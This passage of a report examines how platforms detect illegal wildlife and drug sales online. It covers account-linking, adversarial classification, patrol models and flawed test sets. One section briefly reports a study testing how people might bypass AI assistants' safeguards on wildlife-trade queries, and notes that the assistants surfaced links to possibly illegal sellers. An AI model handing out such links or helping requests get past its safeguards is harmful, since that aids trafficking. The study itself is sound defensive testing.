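normalised similarity = 2 × sim(A, B) / (sim(A, A) + sim(B, B))

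If the advertisements of vendors A and B have a similarity of 0.6, while A's own advertisements score 0.7 against each other and B's score 0.8, the result is (2 × 0.6) / (0.7 + 0.8) = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.8, Saxena and colleagues found 71 potential aliases in the three large markets.

Nobody knows how many of the 71 are correct, because no list of true aliases exists. The BERT model also sometimes confused different vendors who sold the same goods, such as counterfeit banknotes, so it was partly matching products instead of style. Similar usernames were also a poor guide, since only about 24% of pairs with similar names had a similarity of 0.7 or more. Some of the other pairs may include copycats using a known seller's reputation. Saxena and colleagues advise police to treat matches as a starting point for manual investigation and strongly discourage using them as evidence.

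Sales records are harder to fake than writing style. *Adversarial Matching of Dark Net Market Vendor Accounts* (Tai, Soska and Christin, 2019) covers 22,163 accounts that made at least one sale between 2011 and 2018. Software compared the text, goods, prices and sale dates for each of about 245 million pairs of accounts. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that each vote "match" or "no match", then scored each pair by its share of "match" votes. A final step grouped matching accounts.

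The software assigned the accounts to 15,652 sellers. Of these, 12,155 had one account each, and the other 3,497 had 10,008 between them. If the matches are right, 22% of sellers held 45% of the accounts, and counting accounts overestimates the number of sellers. The data cover eight years, so many of these sellers may have moved from one market to the next without running several accounts at once.

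Precision and recall were both above 75%, but the labels came mainly from shared PGP keys, which can be unreliable. During Operation Bayonet, Dutch police took over at least a dozen accounts on Dream Market and posted their own key on all of them. Software that linked accounts by shared keys would have treated these unrelated vendors as one.

Tai and colleagues ran a stricter check using court documents, where they found seven usable cases in which prosecutors had tied several accounts to one person. With the setting used to estimate 15,652 sellers, the software found none of these links. A looser setting found one, and a much lower threshold found at least one link in three more cases. Fewer than 0.01% of the 245 million pairs passed that threshold, but that could still leave up to about 24,500 for someone to review. The software found no links in the remaining three cases, where the sellers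 had kept their lines of business well separated. Seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a score based on shared keys overstates how well the method finds sellers who try to keep their accounts apart.

### Language models and returning users

Newer language models can link accounts by what people reveal about themselves. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that works in four steps:

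1. A model summarises each account's posts into a profile of interests, personal details and habits.
2. Software searches thousands of profiles for the most similar ones.
3. A model compares the best candidates and picks a match or declines to answer.
4. The system ranks or scores its matches by how likely they seem and keeps only those above a threshold.

None of the tests by Lermen and colleagues involved sellers. When they matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, the system found 45% of the true matches at 99% precision. An older method based on fixed attributes, such as employers and cities, found 0.1%. Matching Reddit users across film communities by the films they discussed was harder, and the system found only 2.8% of the true matches at the same precision. It did much better when a user's two sets of posts had more films in common. At 90% precision,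 it found 3% of the true matches for users with one shared film and 48% for those with ten or more.

In the test most similar to a banned seller's return, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into two parts separated by a one-year gap. The system linked about a third of users at 99% precision. However, every user in that test had a true match to find, while most new marketplace accounts don't belong to banned sellers. If 100 of 10,000 new accounts did, and the system made wrong guesses at the same rate as in the test, it would correctly link about 33 accounts and wrongly link about 34. Precision would fall from 99% to roughly 50%.

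Sellers' posts also give models less information. The Reddit users had written many comments about their lives and opinions, while product descriptions are short, repetitive and often follow a template. Models have improved since these tests, but they can't recover personal details that a seller never posted.

The same methods can expose people who have done nothing wrong. Lermen and colleagues present their results as a threat to ordinary users' privacy. Saxena (2026), in *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, extends style matching to escort advertisements, where some sellers are human traffickers, and warns that errors can lead to wrongful accusations. The thesis proposes a framework that covers privacy, fairness, transparency and wider social effects, and assigns responsibilities to developers and investigators. Platforms could sensibly use account linking to decide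 which new accounts a person should review first, and base removal on what the new account sells.

### What companies can share

A company can link a seller's accounts more reliably when it has records from both platforms. Meta has an advantage because it owns Facebook and WhatsApp. Encryption hides the content of WhatsApp messages, but a phone number could still connect accounts on the two services, within the limits of privacy law. Most moves between platforms are also moves between companies, and neither company sees the whole move.

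The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online tries to narrow that gap. Its member companies operate more than 50 digital platforms and share lessons and best practices, partly with the aim of preventing traffickers from shifting between platforms, but no effect has been measured. According to Gray and Haysom, Facebook helped found the Coalition in 2018 and pledged to reduce the illegal online wildlife trade by 80% by 2020. ACCO said in 2020 that illegal wildlife activity on Facebook had increased since 2018.

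Companies can share best practices, such as what kinds of listings to look for. They can also share signals, which are specific phone numbers, pictures or accounts that one company has connected to illegal sales. Instead of the picture itself, a company can send a hash, a short code computed from the image that lets the other company recognise a copy. If a seller posts the same photograph on five sites, one detection could then expose all five listings, so spreading over several platforms would protect the seller less.

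Errors would spread the same way. If one company wrongly flagged a lawful breeder, the breeder could lose accounts on several sites. A listing that breaks one company's rules may also be allowed under another's. Using a shared signal to prompt a review is therefore safer than using it to ban accounts automatically. The signal is also more useful when it includes the evidence behind the flag, so the receiving company can judge the listing for itself.

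### AI assistants as a new route to sellers

A seller who moves loses customers mainly because buyers have to find the new location. AI assistants could reduce that loss by searching for sellers on a buyer's behalf. David Roberts and Jason Nurse of the University of Kent tested how well the assistants' safeguards block requests about threatened species and illegal wildlife trade, and how people might bypass them. *AI platforms offer promise in limiting the illegal wildlife trade* (Miller, 2026) reports that the assistants did better overall than an ordinary Google search at preventing potentially illegal trade. Gemini did best, closely followed by DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT. Some assistants also gave information about legality that could make a buyer reconsider.

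But the researchers also found links to websites that may have been selling wildlife illegally. Safeguards were strongest for well-known animals such as tigers, chimpanzees and slow lorises, and weakest for corals, tarantulas and orchids. Roberts suggests that this reflects society's interests, since the models learn from online text. The study tested what a buyer might find, so it doesn't show that sellers have begun relying on assistants or that buyers have completed purchases through them. Still, companies that run assistants have reason to test their safeguards on less popular species, and to check the links in their assistants' answers as well as the wording.

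## Models of sellers who respond to a detector

Sellers can post plainly, disguise their listings or move them elsewhere, and each choice has drawbacks. Game theory offers ways to predict which they will choose, by modeling the seller and the detector's operator as players who each do best by anticipating the other. These models have been tested mainly in spam filtering and ranger patrols, so for online trafficking they are more useful for reasoning about sellers' choices than for forecasting them.

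### A seller's profit

Suppose a listing is worth 100 to its seller if it survives the detector and every buyer understands it, and disguising it costs 5. Its expected value is

value = 100 × chance of surviving × share of buyers who understand − cost of disguise.

| Listing | Buyers who understand | Survival at first | Value at first | Survival after retraining | Value after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
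| Plain | 100% | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Moderate disguise | 80% | 50% | 35 | 20% | 11 |
| Heavy disguise | 20% | 95% | 14 | 95% | 14 |

All these figures are hypothetical, since the comprehension curves that researchers have measured come from language models reading health misinformation.

At first, sellers do best with moderate disguise, and the detector misses half of their listings. The platform then retrains the detector on examples of moderate disguise. Sellers switch to heavy disguise because a heavily disguised listing is now worth 14 to them and a moderately disguised one is worth 11. Although the detector now misses 95% of their listings, each listing is worth 14 instead of the original 35. The chance that a listing both survives and makes sense to a given buyer has fallen from 40% to 19%.

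The evasion rate alone can therefore mislead, as a small change in the assumptions shows. If only 15% of buyers understood heavy disguise, it would be worth 9.25, and sellers would stay with moderate disguise, which is worth 11. The evasion rate would then be 20% instead of 95%, but a listing would earn only 3 less.

The value of a single listing can also be a misleading guide to a seller's total earnings, because a seller with plenty of stock could post two and a half times as many heavily disguised listings and earn as much as before. Penalties also affect how heavily sellers choose to disguise their listings. If each detected listing cost its seller a further 20, perhaps through a lost account, heavy disguise would be worth 13 after retraining, while plain and moderately disguised listings would lose money. A penalty can deter careless sellers and still push the others towards disguises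 that the detector misses.

### Adversarial classification

A general model of this kind appeared in 2004, when spammers were learning to defeat email filters. In *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the adversary's expected payoff is

Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) [*u*ₐ(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))].

Here *x* is a message, *y* is its true class (spam or legitimate), and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of that combination. *A*(*x*) is the message after any disguise, and *C* is the filter's verdict on it. The adversary gains *u*ₐ from the verdict and pays *W* for the disguise. The filter's operator has a similar payoff,

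Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) [*u*ᵒ(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *V*(*x*)],

where *u*ᵒ is what the operator gains or loses from the verdict and *V* is the cost of measuring the message's features.

The operator moves first and trains a filter as if nobody will respond. The adversary then finds the lowest-cost disguise that gets each message through, and uses it only if the cost is less than the adversary would gain. The operator responds with a new filter that anticipates these disguises. Each player knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the adversary also knows the original filter. Dalvi and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, exists when every disguise has the same cost, but they leave the general case open.

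The new filter works backwards from each message *x*′ that arrives. It adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the adversary would have turned into *x*′:

*P*ₐ(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), over every *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *x*′.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Their software simulated a spammer who could make up to 20 changes to each message.

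| Simulated disguise | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not applicable |
| Extra words | 481 | 93 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Neither filter blocked more than two legitimate messages. The drop from 481 misses to 93 is a large improvement, but the new filter had a full description of the spammer's method, and no platform knows its sellers' methods that fully.

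The players could also keep adapting without reaching an equilibrium, as in a simulation with extra words where the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers had used a set of innocent words, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent. The spammers then dropped them, and the next filter treated them as innocent again. The same cycle could occur in the seller example. If the platform retrained its detector only on heavily disguised listings, and the survival rate of moderately disguised ones returned to 50%, a moderately disguised listing would again be worth 35.

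### Strategic classification

An operator can avoid reacting after the fact by choosing a rule that already allows for disguise. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule *f*, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and responds. The rule gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A Contestant who starts with features *x* changes them to

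Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of the change. Going from −1 to +1 gains 2, so the Contestant will pay anything less than 2 to be accepted. The Jury's payoff is the probability of judging the original features correctly,

Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))],

where *h*(*x*) is the true label.

The Contestant knows the rule and the costs. The Jury also knows the costs, but in the more realistic version of the game it learns the true labels only from examples. The stable outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the Jury commits first to the rule that is best for it, given that the Contestant will respond as well as possible.

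For one class of cost functions, the best rule is a stricter threshold. Suppose a platform scores animal listings by how much evidence of lawful origin they contain, and lawful listings score above 5. Each extra point costs the seller 1, and sellers will pay only if the total is less than 2. If the platform accepts scores of 5 or more, an illegal seller at 3.5 will pay 1.5 to reach the threshold. If it requires 7, that seller would need to pay 3.5 and will give up. Only sellers who started above 5 can reach 7 for less than 2.

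The stricter rule also burdens lawful sellers. A breeder who starts at 5.5 must now spend 1.5 on additional evidence. Dalvi and colleagues' model omits this burden because it assumes that only the adversary changes anything.

Costs in real markets may not follow such a simple pattern. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, which are rules that are better than similar rules. No efficient method can always find one unless P and PLS, two classes of computational problems, are the same. These are worst-case results, so an operator may still find a good rule for a particular market.

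### Performative prediction

Both of these models need a figure for what disguise costs. Performative prediction, a framework from 2020, leaves out the individual seller and describes only how the data as a whole respond. If θ stands for a detector's settings, *D*(θ) is the mix of listings that appears once the platform uses those settings. The detector's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about,

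*PR*(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over listings *z* drawn from *D*(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on one listing.

The platform moves first, the market responds, and the platform retrains on what it then sees:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over listings drawn from *D*(θₜ).

The platform doesn't need to know sellers' costs or motives, and the framework doesn't specify what sellers know. A detector is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it would leave it unchanged.

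Whether repeated retraining settles depends on how strongly sellers respond to the detector. Let θ be the amount of disguise that a detector is tuned for, and suppose sellers respond with an average disguise of 2 + 0.5θ. If θ starts at 0 and the platform updates it to the latest average each time it retrains, θ goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. If sellers respond with 2 + 1.5θ instead, θ goes to 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25 and keeps growing. In a real market, the growth would stop when buyers could no longer understand the listings.

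A detector can be stable under retraining and still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the settings with the highest performative risk. Something similar could happen on a platform that trains only on listings it has already caught. If sellers moved to a disguise the detector never flags, the training data would contain no sign of it, and the detector would appear stable.

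### Ranger patrols

Enforcement models have been field-tested most extensively in national parks. In a security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every place commits to a random mix of patrols. Attackers can learn how often guards visit each place, but not where they will go on a given day. The usual stable outcome is again a Stackelberg equilibrium. Wildlife versions estimate poachers' behaviour from patrol records instead of assuming that poachers are perfectly rational.

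The best-known system is the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which researchers have tested in Uganda, Cambodia, Malaysia and China, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020). It divides a park into squares of one kilometre and chooses patrols to maximise

expected finds = Σ Pr(poaching in the square) × Pr(rangers find it, if it is there).

Both probabilities can depend on patrol effort, since patrols may deter poachers as well as find their snares.

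In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested the prediction part of PAWS in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and did not tell the rangers which ones the model rated as risky. The table shows how many of the patrolled squares had signs of poaching.

| Trial | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
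|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0 |

The Cambodian results are more convincing. In the first Murchison Falls trial, rangers walked about 4.0 kilometres per high-risk square and 1.3 per low-risk square, so they had a better chance of finding snares where the model predicted them. In the first Srepok trial, the distances were nearly equal, at 2.5 and 2.3 kilometres.

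Rangers at Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. That increase is weaker evidence for the model because the patrols went to neglected areas where snares may have built up, and there was no comparison group. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reports that by November 2020, PAWS was part of the latest update to SMART, software that rangers already used widely.

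These trials tested whether the model could predict poaching, but not whether poachers changed their behaviour afterwards. For that, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, analysed seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They modelled the chance of finding illegal activity in a square as

logistic(*z* + γ × patrols now + β × past patrols here + η × past patrols in neighbouring squares),

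where *z* is how attractive the square is to poachers. The estimate of β was negative, which suggests deterrence. With monthly data it was −0.165, so one extra unit of past patrol effort on the researchers' scale went with odds about 15% lower. The estimate of η was positive, which suggests that patrols displaced some poaching to nearby squares. Rangers also tend to patrol near places where poaching is already common, however, and that could produce part of the same pattern.

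Like rangers, a platform's human reviewers can't look everywhere. The platform could assign them a random mix of groups and accounts, weighted towards those with the highest predicted risk, so that sellers can't rely on any group or account going unchecked. The field tests don't show that this would work online, where sellers may move more easily than poachers do.

### How real sellers differ from the models

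The least realistic assumption is that each side knows everything about the other. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely to hold, though they think each side can make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and study adversaries who have to learn about it.

Sellers who learn by trial and error respond late. In the profit example, many would still be using moderate disguise just after the retraining, so the evasion rate would drop from 50% to 20%, then climb to 95% as they learned that heavy disguise was more profitable. Meanwhile, the value of a listing would fall from 35 to 11, then rise to 14. A platform would overstate its success if it measured only the first few weeks, and might wrongly conclude that it had failed if it looked only at the later evasion rate. Real delays may be long, since some ivory sellers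 on eBay were still using code words that investigators had identified more than two years earlier.

Sellers also differ in skill. Suppose 70% of illegal listings stay undisguised whatever the platform does, and the rest come from sellers who always choose the most profitable disguise. Recall would fall from 78% to 64.5% after the retraining, rather than from 50% to 5% as it would if every seller chose the most profitable disguise. The models can overestimate how quickly a detector decays in a market where many people sell openly. But if enforcement mostly removes unskilled sellers, those who remain will increasingly resemble the sellers in the models.

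Nobody outside the trade knows the sellers' costs well, but a rough estimate may be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews and tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They defined cost as lost revenue, so removing a web address or phone number cost a lot, while changing the number of words cost little. They deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs and let simulated spammers respond according to the true ones. The algorithm still outperformed a standard support vector machine, even when spammers changed their posts only a little. This is encouraging for detectors that rely on features a sale depends on, but the spammers were simulated and the test did not involve contraband.

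Another way to deal with unknown costs is to plan for several possibilities, as Xu, Perrault and colleagues do when they choose anti-poaching patrols by minimax regret. For each possible set of poacher behaviours, regret is the gap between the best result the defender could have achieved and the result of the chosen plan. The defender picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A platform could compare detector updates in the same way, using a range of guesses about how many buyers understand each disguise.

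### Whether to publish a detector's rules

A platform could hide its rules from sellers, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information can leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. They accept that good performance may sometimes require secrecy.

Hiding a rule can even increase errors. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define

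price of opacity = error when people must guess the rule − error when they know it.

When this price is positive, they recommend openness. The earlier scoring example shows how it can be positive. The platform set its threshold at 7 because it expected lawful sellers between 5 and 7 to add evidence. If it keeps the threshold secret, some of those sellers will stop at 6, and the platform will reject their lawful listings. But the price can also be negative, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes.

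Secrecy can also backfire when people learn from a platform's past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the operator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where a higher γ gives more weight to the past. At γ = 0.9, the factor is ten. The bound describes the worst case, so actual mistakes could rise much less or not at all.

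These arguments for openness apply best to rules designed with sellers' responses in mind. They apply less well to a lexicon, because a seller can easily replace a listed word and a lawful seller gains little from seeing the list. The risk of disclosure is clear in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, where an ordinary filter missed every spam message once the spammer knew how it worked and could add words.

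Platforms can publish what they ban, what evidence a lawful seller must provide and how to appeal, since knowing that a verifiable permit is required doesn't easily help a trafficker evade the rule. They have good reason to keep word lists, score thresholds and incidental signals confidential, though sellers will probably work some of them out eventually. A platform can also announce that it makes random checks without revealing whom it will check. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* warns that randomised decisions can be legally problematic, even when they are needed for the best accuracy. Choosing at random which accounts a person reviews is probably easier to defend than choosing at random which listings to remove.

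## Why fixed test sets overstate performance

A fixed test set is a collection of labelled examples that does not change in response to the detector. Most published scores for trafficking detectors come from these sets, and the way researchers usually build them tends to raise the scores. The biggest problems are overlap between training and test data, labels that come from earlier detectors, and an unrealistic share of illegal listings.

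### A score of 99.3%

Leng, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Lightweight and Effective Coded-Slang Detection for Cyber-Drug Intelligence*, report an F1 score of 99.3% for a detector of coded drug language in Chinese. F1, which combines precision and recall, can also be calculated from counts:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

*TP* is the number of illegal listings the detector flags, *FP* the number of lawful ones it flags, and *FN* the number of illegal ones it misses. The test set had 1,000 texts, of which about 495 concerned drugs, judging by the other models' scores in the study. The detector missed two of these and wrongly flagged five innocent texts, so F1 was 986 / (986 + 5 + 2) = 0.993.

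The detector is a small neural network that looks for telling sequences of three to five words. It takes about two milliseconds per text, so a platform could run it cheaply. Its training and test texts came from a balanced collection of 10,000, which included social media posts, court documents and police reports. Leng and colleagues also used software to generate sentences by combining lexicon terms with various sentence structures. They mention generating more than 5,000 drug sentences and more than 5,000 innocent ones, enough to fill the whole collection, but don't say what share of the final 10,000 texts was synthetic.

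The social media posts may not be dealers' own words either. All the examples in the paper come from accounts run by state media, prosecutors and public-awareness campaigns, which were presumably warning readers about how dealers talk. The score therefore measures how well the model separates texts like these from similar innocent ones. Leng and colleagues also tested two much simpler models, a support vector machine and naive Bayes. Both reached an F1 of about 0.97, so vocabulary alone seems to have been enough for most of the task.

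### Overlap between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. Leng and colleagues shuffled their texts and put 80% in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 10% in the test set. If *k* texts share a code word, the chance that a test text has at least one of the others in the training set is about

1 − 0.2^(*k* − 1).

The figure is 80% for a pair of texts and 99.8% for a group of five. Since software generated many sentences from one lexicon, most code words in the test set had probably appeared in training. A model can then score well by matching memorized words, much like a lexicon lookup.

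The text preparation may also have leaked information about the test texts. Before the model processed a text, software divided it into words using a dictionary of known drug terms and replaced variant spellings with standard ones. The researchers kept adding to the dictionary while labelling, before they separated out the test texts, so it could have included terms from those texts, whereas it would not include code words invented after deployment.

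The same problem arises when a seller or template appears in both training and test data. In *Text classification to streamline online wildlife trade analyses*, Stringham, Moncayo and colleagues (2021) trained models to remove irrelevant advertisements from an Australian site where people trade pet birds. They labelled 16,509 listings from five months of 2019 and used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. F1 was above 0.95 for recognising advertisements for domestic poultry, but anyone who posted several similar advertisements during those months could appear in both training and test data. Stringham and colleagues warn that results will vary between websites.

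A developer can prevent this overlap by keeping related examples together. Firoozfar and colleagues did this for the simpler models they compared with language models, putting all posts collected with the same keyword in either the training set or the test set. Two word- and character-based classifiers then had macro F1 scores of only 0.68 and 0.67, while the best language model reached 0.84. The researchers give no scores for an ordinary random split, so the study doesn't show how much leakage would have raised the classifiers' scores.

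### Labels that come from earlier detectors

Test sets often contain only the illegal listings that somebody has already found. Suppose a platform has 1,000 illegal listings, 600 plain and 400 disguised. An old lexicon caught 540 of the plain ones and 20 of the disguised ones, and these 560 become the illegal examples in a test set. A new detector finds 95% of plain listings and 20% of disguised ones, whether or not the lexicon caught them. Its recall on the test set is

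(0.95 × 540 + 0.20 × 20) / 560 ≈ 92%,

but its recall on all 1,000 is only 65%. If the other 440 illegal listings enter the test set with a "lawful" label, the new detector will also flag about 133 of them, and the test will count those correct flags as false positives. The comparison then favours whichever new detector most resembles the old one.

Malware researchers have measured a similar effect. They often label an app malicious only if a minimum number of antivirus programs flag it, and discard apps that fewer programs flag. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) calculate that a minimum of four excludes more than 56% of the suspicious apps in a large public archive. When they rebuilt one test collection with a minimum of two instead of 15, a detector's average F1 over time dropped from 0.84 to 0.77. On a second collection, changing the minimum made no clear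 difference.

Labels from known terms can still be useful for training if the test labels come from somewhere else. Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, trained a drug-jargon detector on forum posts labelled automatically using a list of 46 known drug names. Only 5% to 6% of sentences contained one of the names. To stop the model from memorising the names, the researchers hid the word being classified from one part of the system, which used only the rest of the sentence. A second part used the word itself, and the system combined the two results.

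Song and colleagues tested the system on human-labelled sentences. On average, it found about four times as many different drug terms as methods that rely on word lists. The forum posts were from 2008 to 2017 and included general discussion of drugs, so the result doesn't show how well the system would find current offers for sale.

For trafficking, independent labels could come from investigators' manual searches, user reports or a random sample of unflagged listings. Each source has gaps, but these sources are less likely to miss the same listings as the old detector.

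### Too many illegal listings

Half the texts in the Chinese test were about drugs, a far higher share than on an ordinary platform. Precision and F1 depend on that share, but recall does not. The table applies the detector's test results, 99.6% recall and false flags on 1.0% of innocent texts, to other shares of drug texts.

| Share of texts about drugs | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the test) | 99% | 0.99 |
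| 5% | 84% | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 34% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.17 |

The lower rates are plausible because only about 5% of Barbosa and colleagues' search results were relevant, and the relevant share of a platform's full traffic would be much smaller. The 9% is also uncertain because it depends on only five false positives, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 4% to 24%.

The share of drug texts can also change which model looks best. Naive Bayes missed 31 of the drug texts but wrongly flagged only one innocent text. If 0.1% of texts concerned drugs, its F1 would be about 0.48, compared with 0.17 for the neural network that scored highest on the balanced test. The published ranking may therefore not hold on real traffic. This doesn't prove that naive Bayes is better, because the difference between its one false positive and the neural network's five could be chance.

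One reason researchers use balanced sets is to save labelling time. Stringham and colleagues labelled about 161 listings an hour. At that speed, finding 500 illegal listings in random traffic, where one in 1,000 is illegal, would take about 3,100 hours.

Using two samples requires less labelling. The developer measures recall on a collection with many illegal listings and the false positive rate on a random sample of ordinary traffic, then puts both into the formula for precision, along with a realistic rate of illegal listings. If the detector flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen lawful listings, its actual false positive rate is probably below 0.1%. Labelling that sample would take about 19 hours.

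### Time-ordered tests of malware detectors

Random splits also let a detector train on examples that are newer than the ones it has to classify. Malware researchers were early to measure how much this matters. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. In each period, the harmless and malicious examples must come from the same dates. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise an app's age.
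3. The share of malicious examples in the test data must match the share in the real world, which they estimated at 10% for Android apps.

The table compares two ways of testing two well-known malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. The first is ten-fold cross-validation, which mixes the years, and the second trains on apps from 2014 and tests on apps from 2015 and 2016. The share of malware is the same in training and testing.

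| Detector and share of malware | F1, years mixed | F1, time-ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 10% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, 10% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin, 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid, 90% | 0.97 | 0.96 |

When 90% of the apps were malicious, scores on the time-ordered test hardly fell. An unrealistic mix of malicious and benign apps can therefore hide the decay that a time-ordered test is meant to detect.

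To summarise decay in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT. For a measure *f*, such as F1, calculated in each of *N* periods,

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, for *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

A detector that stays perfect has an AUT of 1. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector. MaMaDroid would have seemed the best of the three based on the highest scores in the original papers.

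AUT averages performance over time, so it can conceal a steep fall. Leng and colleagues tested their drug-slang detector over three months, and its accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.986 and then 0.963. Errors rose from about two to 37 per 1,000 texts, yet the AUT for accuracy is 0.983, which looks stable. The researchers attribute the decline to changing slang, but they don't explain how they sampled or labelled each month's texts, so other causes are possible.

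Later malware research has covered longer periods. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compiled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. Detectors trained on the code and declared permissions of apps from 2013 had an F1 of about 0.90 on apps from 2014. Their F1 fell to about 0.40 for 2016–17 and 0.30 for 2018–25, though scores varied widely and did not always get worse with time. By one measure, the harmless apps changed more than the malicious ones. If the same is true of online markets, a detector could become less accurate because lawful listings change, even if traffickers do nothing new.

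These numbers can't predict how quickly a trafficking detector will lose accuracy, because apps and listings change for different reasons. *Hatevolution* (2025) provides some evidence from language, finding that fixed hate-speech tests become unreliable as usage changes, but nobody has shown the same for trafficking over several years.

### Splits that match the intended use

A developer can hold back different parts of the data to estimate how the detector will do in different situations.

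| Split by | What stays out of training | What the test score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Everything posted after a cutoff | Performance on later listings |
| Seller | All known accounts of the test sellers, and copies of their listings | Performance on new sellers |
| Code word | All listings with the test terms, and those terms' dictionary entries | Performance on new vocabulary |
| Language | All listings in the test language | Performance in a language without training examples |
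| Platform | All listings from the test platform | Performance on a new site |

A split by date requires data that cover enough time. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a single snapshot can't show drift no matter how it is divided. The result also depends on the cutoff date. When Chow and colleagues trained a malware detector on one year and tested it on the next, its AUT ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the years. They recommend repeating the test with several cutoffs and reporting the average and the spread.

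Results from one platform may not carry over to another. In Chow and colleagues' tests, the malware detector Drebin had an F1 of 0.78 when trained and tested on apps from Google Play, but 0.27 when trained on Google Play and tested on other app stores. In another test, the harmless training apps came from one source and the malware from the other. F1 was 0.90 when the test data kept this arrangement and 0.08 when the researchers swapped the sources, because the detector had mostly learned where apps came from. A trafficking detector could fail in the same way if its illegal training examples came from police files and its lawful ones from a shopping site.

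Leng and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.998 on both Weibo and WeChat, but the training data included texts from both platforms, so the scores don't show how well the detector would work on a platform it wasn't trained on.

Strict splits can also make a detector look worse than it is in ordinary use, because real traffic includes familiar sellers and old code words. Suppose 60% of next month's illegal listings come from sellers in the training data, and the detector finds 95% of those but only 50% of listings from new sellers. Overall recall would be 77%. A random split might give a figure near 95%, and a split by seller would give 50%. Reporting results separately for familiar and new sellers lets a platform see both the overall performance and the lower recall on new sellers.

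Before relying on the Chinese detector, a platform would need to know the detector's recall on real dealers' posts with terms absent from both the training data and the dictionary, and its false positive rate on a large random sample of the platform's own traffic. The headline accuracy also needs checking, because the paper reports 0.9930 in its results but 0.9981 in its conclusion. The second figure is impossible on a test of 1,000 texts, where accuracy must be a multiple of 0.001.

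### What fixed test sets are still good for

Fixed test sets are easy to reuse and contain the same examples for every detector, so they are suitable for comparing models if the data are realistic and the differences are large enough. In the Chinese study, the neural network made seven errors and a version of BERT made 11. With only 1,000 texts, that difference is too small to establish which model is better.

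Fixed test sets are also useful for catching regressions, which are new failures introduced by an update. A developer can run each new version on the same listings and examine every one that the previous version found but the new one misses. These losses may not show in the overall score, because an update that finds 30 more disguised listings but misses 30 plain ones that the previous version found has the same recall as before. Even an old set of plain, well-documented cases works well for this purpose, because a detector that can't find those is not ready for use.

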